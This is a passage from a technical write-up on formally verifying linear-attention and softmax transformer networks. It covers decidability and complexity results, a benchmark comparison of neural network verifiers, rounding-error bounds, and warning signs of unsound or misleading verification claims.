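| $b$ bits, problem size counts the digits of $b$ | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, and EXPSPACE those that it can solve with exponential memory.

The undecidability proof turns the model into a checker for a Minsky machine, a simple computer with a finite program and two counters. Whether such a machine ever stops is undecidable. The input text lists the machine's steps in order. The first layer adds up the increments and decrements to get the counter values. The second retrieves the previous program state, so that a ReLU network can check whether the step was legal. The third adds up the violations, and the model accepts if there are none and the machine has stopped.

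The second layer uses a fixed decay, $h_t=\tfrac14h_{t-1}+x_t$, where $x_t$ is 0 or 1. If both the current and the previous bit are 0, $h_t$ lies between 0 and $1/12$. If only the previous bit is 1, it lies between $1/4$ and $1/3$. If the current bit is 1, both intervals shift up by 1. None of the four intervals overlap, so a ReLU network can recover the previous bit from $h_t$.

Unnormalized additive attention fits the layer definition except in its readout. Its gate is the identity and its increment is $\phi(k_t)v_t^\top$, but its readout multiplies the state by the query's features, and no ReLU network computes such a product exactly. A head with constant query and key features avoids this product. It sums the values, and the feedforward network after it can serve as $\psi$.

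This is enough for NP-hardness with bounded length, because that proof needs only one layer with an identity gate. The proof encodes problems such as whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 7 add up to 10. The text lists the chosen numbers by position, the head adds them up and counts how often each occurs, and the ReLU network accepts if the sum is 10 and no number occurs twice. For example, it accepts the text "first, third" because 3 + 7 = 10.

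Undecidability takes one more step for additive attention, because the proof needs the decay of $\tfrac14$. The following adaptation isn't in the paper. If the short convolution that most recent designs apply before attention produces the value $x_{t-1}-x_{t-2}$, with zeros before the text begins, the running sum is

$$\sum_{r\leq t}(x_{r-1}-x_{r-2})=x_{t-1},$$

so the head returns the previous token without any decay. Unnormalized additive attention with such a convolution, constant features and ReLU feedforward layers is therefore undecidable to verify over texts of any length. For gated linear attention, a gate fixed at $\tfrac14$ makes the original proof work directly. A normalizer would turn the sums into averages, which neither proof covers.

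Rounding to a fixed number of bits makes the problem decidable, since the model then has finitely many states. If each layer's state is the same at two positions in a text, deleting the part between them doesn't change the answer. Alsmann and Lange conclude that if a model with $L$ layers, $d$ state entries per layer and $b$ bits accepts any text, it accepts a text of at most $2^{2Ldb}$ tokens. For a single layer with a 64-by-64 state and 8-bit numbers, that is $2^{65{,}536}$ tokens.

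The lower bounds in the table are higher for input-dependent gates. A gate that is 1 or 0 depending on the current token lets the state record whether a condition has held ever since some earlier event, and with enough of these records the model can check any formula of a standard temporal logic. Alsmann and Lange couldn't build the same construction with a fixed gate. Whether fixed gates are easier to verify remains open.

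A deployed model usually has a maximum context length, and with the length written out as in the third row, the problem is NP-complete for both kinds of gate. Verifying an ordinary ReLU network against linear properties is also NP-complete, so recurrence doesn't change the complexity class, but it does make the problem larger. For a context of 100,000 tokens, any exact method that unrolls the network has to handle 100,000 copies of the layer.

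## Running a verifier and judging a claimed gain

The hardness results describe the worst case, but someone with a particular network also needs to know whether existing tools accept linear attention and how much those tools can prove about it. Troxell and colleagues appear to have published the only direct test. In May 2026 they ran five general-purpose verifiers on small linear-attention classifiers, softmax classifiers and polynomial networks.

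### Networks with known answers

When a verifier times out on an ordinary network, nobody knows whether the property was true. Troxell and colleagues' program VeriStress-GT constructs a network's weights instead of training them, and supplies a separate argument that the network is robust. A verifier that reports a counterexample on one of these networks is therefore wrong, and one that times out has failed to prove a true property.

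For linear attention, the argument applies the bound for a dominant key both before and after the perturbation. For every query and every input in the box, that key's weight must be at least $\rho$ times the combined weight of the others. If the other values lie within a distance $D$ of the dominant one, and each of the $d$ coordinates of a token moves by at most $\epsilon$, the output moves by at most

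$$\Delta=\frac{2}{1+\rho}\,D+\Big(1+\frac{2}{1+\rho}\Big)\,\epsilon\sqrt d\,\lVert W_V\rVert ,$$

where $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the values. Suppose the layers after attention change each class score by at most $L$ per unit of change in the attention output. With $n$ tokens, the prediction can't change if the margin exceeds $2L\sqrt n\,\Delta$.

The small head satisfies the condition with $\rho=0.82/0.38=2.16$. Its values are the constants 1 and −1, so $D=2$, the second term vanishes and $\Delta=1.27$. The output moves by at most 0.30, from 0.667 down to 0.367, so the bound is about four times too large even before the factors 2 and $\sqrt n$ are included.

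For softmax, the construction requires each query's highest-scoring key to keep the highest score throughout the box, and the margin to exceed a bound on how far the output can move. The proof of robustness uses only the second requirement, and the bound in it is loose. If no score moves by more than $\delta$, the changes in the attention weights add up to at most $\delta$, but for $n$ tokens the paper's bound allows $n\delta/2$, which is 16 times as much when $n = 32$. An instance that barely meets the paper's condition can therefore be far from having a counterexample.

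### What the five tools proved

The verifiers ran on 32 processor cores, with a limit of 600 seconds for the attention instances and 360 seconds for the polynomial ones. α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound and includes Shi and colleagues' method for splitting products and divisions. NeuralSAT uses a search method from solvers for logical formulas. PyRAT propagates sets of possible values through the network.

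| Verifier | Linear attention, 18 instances | Softmax, 17 instances | Polynomial, 22 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 18 proved, 95.6 s | 17 proved, 137.8 s | 16 proved, 111.2 s |
| NeuralSAT | 18 proved, 69.7 s | 17 proved, 140.1 s | 11 proved, 140.4 s |
| PyRAT | not supported | 17 proved, 6.1 s | none proved, all timed out |
| Marabou | not supported | not supported | error |
| nnenum | not supported | not supported | error |

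The times are averages that count each timeout at the full time limit. Three tools handled softmax but only two handled linear attention, so replacing softmax can leave a user with fewer tools. PyRAT had the fastest softmax proofs in the table but did not handle linear attention, so its users would not benefit from the replacement.

The times can't show which kind of attention is easier to verify because the two sets differ in too many other ways. The linear networks had 2 to 6 tokens, 10 classes and radii of 0.02 to 0.08. The softmax networks had 2 to 32 tokens, 50 classes and radii of 0.0005 to 0.01. Every tool that accepted a set also proved all of it, so the proved fractions don't show which kind is easier either.

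A fairer synthetic test would be easy to generate. The dominant-key argument requires only that the weights are nonnegative and that the head divides by their sum, so it also holds for softmax. A softmax head meets the condition if the dominant key's score exceeds every other score by at least $\log(\rho(n-1))$, which is about 2.3 for six tokens and $\rho=2$. A generator could then produce pairs of networks with the same values, classifier, box and $\rho$.

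The polynomial networks are relevant because unnormalized attention with identity features is also a polynomial. Each network has one hidden layer that raises linear combinations of the inputs to a fixed power. In a separate series with five instances per setting, α,β-CROWN proved every instance up to degree 16 in about 8 seconds each, but only two of five at degree 22. Moving the box closer to the decision boundary, from a distance of 0.005 to 0.0001, cut the number proved from five to one. Varying the number of inputs from 50 to 300 and the hidden width from 50 to 500 made almost no difference.

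Three layers of attention with identity features already reach degree 27. They also multiply different quantities together, and such products are probably harder to bound than a power of a single quantity. The labels in this set are also weaker than the others, because Troxell and colleagues checked that the boundary stays out of each box by a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which is good evidence but not a proof.

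### Support in other tools

The field's annual competition adds little evidence on linear attention. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, and no benchmark is labelled as linear attention. The main attention benchmark consists of two softmax vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three. Its designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which divides by constants after training. Eight of the 13 tools entered this benchmark.

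Verifiers may not lack support for linear attention for long. A team at Stony Brook University used an AI coding agent to build the verifier vibecheck in two months. It entered every benchmark and placed second to α,β-CROWN. Writing a new bound for linear attention is therefore probably a small obstacle, but someone has to check that the bound is sound.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) provides such a check for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, but not for linear attention. It contains 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, so a tool that proves one of these properties must have a bug. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. VeriStress-GT includes linear attention, but only robust instances, so it can catch false counterexamples but not false proofs. Before trusting a tool on linear attention, a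 user should plant a few counterexamples in linear-attention networks and see whether the tool still claims a proof.

### Enclosing a layer with its rounding errors

Roy and Karmakar (2026), in *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, prove bounds for unnormalized linear attention that include rounding. They set a transformer's weights by hand so that one pass through a block of layers carries out one step of an algorithm for finding cause-and-effect graphs in data. Their theorem limits how far the computed output can be from the exact one. For each intermediate quantity it carries a limit $B$ on the size and a limit $E$ on the error. A product gets

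$$E_{xy}=B_xE_y+E_xB_y+E_xE_y+\text{rounding}.$$

The rule also works when the error is the half-width of an input box, which makes it a simple interval verifier. In the small head, $q_1$ and $k_{11}$ both have size 1 and can each change by up to 0.1, so the rule bounds the change in their product by 0.21. The resulting interval is $[0.79,1.21]$, slightly wider than the true range of $[0.81,1.21]$.

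The theorem therefore gives sound bounds for such layers, but it excludes softmax, normalizers and every other division by a variable. The bounds are also very loose, with a median ratio of bound to actual error between about 6,000 and 8,000 over 135 test cases, depending on the number format. The looseness hardly matters in 64-bit arithmetic, where the largest error in the graph weights was about $2\cdot10^{-16}$. In six cases with 16-bit numbers, the bounds exceeded the largest number the format can hold, although the program itself ran without trouble.

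One of their rounding examples also applies to the delta rule. With $\beta=1$ and a key of length 1, the rule replaces an old value by adding the new value minus the old one. If the old value is 1 and the new one is $2^{-30}$, a 32-bit program rounds the difference to −1 and stores 0, whereas a proof in real arithmetic would show that the key returns exactly $2^{-30}$. The error is about a billionth, but RMSNorm can enlarge it when the whole output is near zero.

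### A matched comparison

No published study appears to have trained a softmax network and a linear-attention network to the same accuracy and then verified both. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) comes closest. It replaces softmax with sparsemax so that a solver for mixed-integer programs with quadratic constraints can search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Roy and Karmakar trained small softmax and linear models on the same data but verified only the network they had built by hand.

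A fair test would go as follows.

1. **Train matched pairs.** Use the same architecture with ReLU feedforward layers, change only the attention, and train several pairs from different random seeds. If one network trains with a verifier's bounds, the other must too. Such training accounted for most of what ARC-Tran certified, so it could easily hide the effect of attention.
2. **Match the accuracy, including recall.** Perplexity alone won't reveal a recall gap. If the linear network can't catch up, report the shortfall next to the proofs.
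3. **Fix the inputs and boxes in advance.** Both networks need the same test inputs and the same perturbations. For text, the box usually sits around the word vectors, so the pair should share frozen vectors. Otherwise a network could learn longer vectors, and the same $\epsilon$ would be a smaller change for it.
4. **Use the same tool, hardware and time limit, with equal tuning.** Then repeat the test with the best available method for each network, such as sorting for softmax and clearing the denominator for the linear head. A weak softmax relaxation would make linear attention look better than it is.
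5. **Report three fractions at several radii.** These are the shares of all inputs that the verifier proved, that an attack refuted, and that neither settled. Add the running time and the gap between the verified bound and the best attack.

Comparing two networks only by the fraction of their correct answers that have proofs is misleading if their accuracies differ. A network with 80% accuracy and proofs for half of its correct answers has proofs for 40% of all inputs. A network with 90% accuracy needs proofs for about 44% of its correct answers to match that. With 100 test inputs, a proved fraction of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence of a gain.

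The gap to the best attack matters because, as Ataei points out, a loose certificate looks the same as a fragile model. The small head shows how the proved fraction alone can mislead. Suppose the property is that the output stays above 0.2, and the verifier uses the sorted bounds.

| | ReLU features | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Output without perturbation | 0.667 | 0.380 |
| Lowest output an attack can find | 0.367 | 0.217 |
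| Verified lower bound | 0.296 | 0.168 |
| Gap between the last two | 0.071 | 0.048 |
| Gap as a share of the output's true range | 15% | 15% |

The verifier proves the property for the ReLU head but not for the softmax head, although it is true for both. The bounds are equally loose relative to how far each output can move, so the proof succeeds for the ReLU head only because its output starts further from the threshold. On a real network, this would be a gain in robustness, which training for a larger margin might also provide, rather than evidence that linear attention is easier to verify.

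For large networks, the true minimum is unknown, so the lowest value found by an attack is used instead. Both networks should be tested using the same attack with the same effort. The vision-transformer benchmark, for example, used 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. A weak attack widens the gap to the verified bound and makes a good verifier look loose.

That benchmark also removes every image that an attack breaks or that plain bound propagation already proves. This filter makes sense for comparing tools, but it would distort a comparison of networks. If linear attention made 80% of the images easy to prove, the filter would remove those images and the results would not show the gain.

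### Signs of a false gain

**The tool verified a different network.** When a tool rejects an operation, the quickest fix is to simplify the network, for example by dropping a normalizer or replacing a gate. The proof then holds only for the simplified network. Measuring accuracy and recall on the exact file the verifier reads would show whether the change matters. Instances the tool rejects should count as unproved, because leaving them out raises the proved fraction.

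**A result reported as "proved" is not always a proof.** The competition tool SobolBox can report that a property holds because sampling and optimization found no violation, and its author describes these answers as unsound. One method in the tool NNV gives only probabilistic guarantees. Such results belong in a separate column.

**A verifier's answer depends on a numerical tolerance.** In the VeriStress-GT runs, Marabou reported five false counterexamples, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Several tools made such errors when the radius was set to 0.999 times the exact robust radius. In earlier competitions, a counterexample could lie slightly outside the input box, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both answers could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues now require a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint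 by no more than $10^{-4}$, the counterexample still earns points, but it can't overrule another tool's proof. A proof with a margin below $10^{-4}$ is worth rerunning in 64-bit arithmetic.

Troxell and colleagues found a verifier that checked the competing classes one after another and returned only the last answer, so its result could depend on the order of the classes. If an earlier class produced a counterexample and the last did not, the tool reported a proof. Shuffling the classes and running the tool again is a simple test for this bug.

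**The normalizer's lower bound is near zero.** A verifier that can't prove that the normalizer stays away from zero may produce a huge bound, an error or NaN ("not a number"). In most programming languages, checking whether NaN is below zero returns false, so a program that rejects only negative bounds can count NaN as a pass. Each run should record the smallest proved lower bound on the normalizer over all queries and layers, and any proof where that bound isn't positive should count as a failure.
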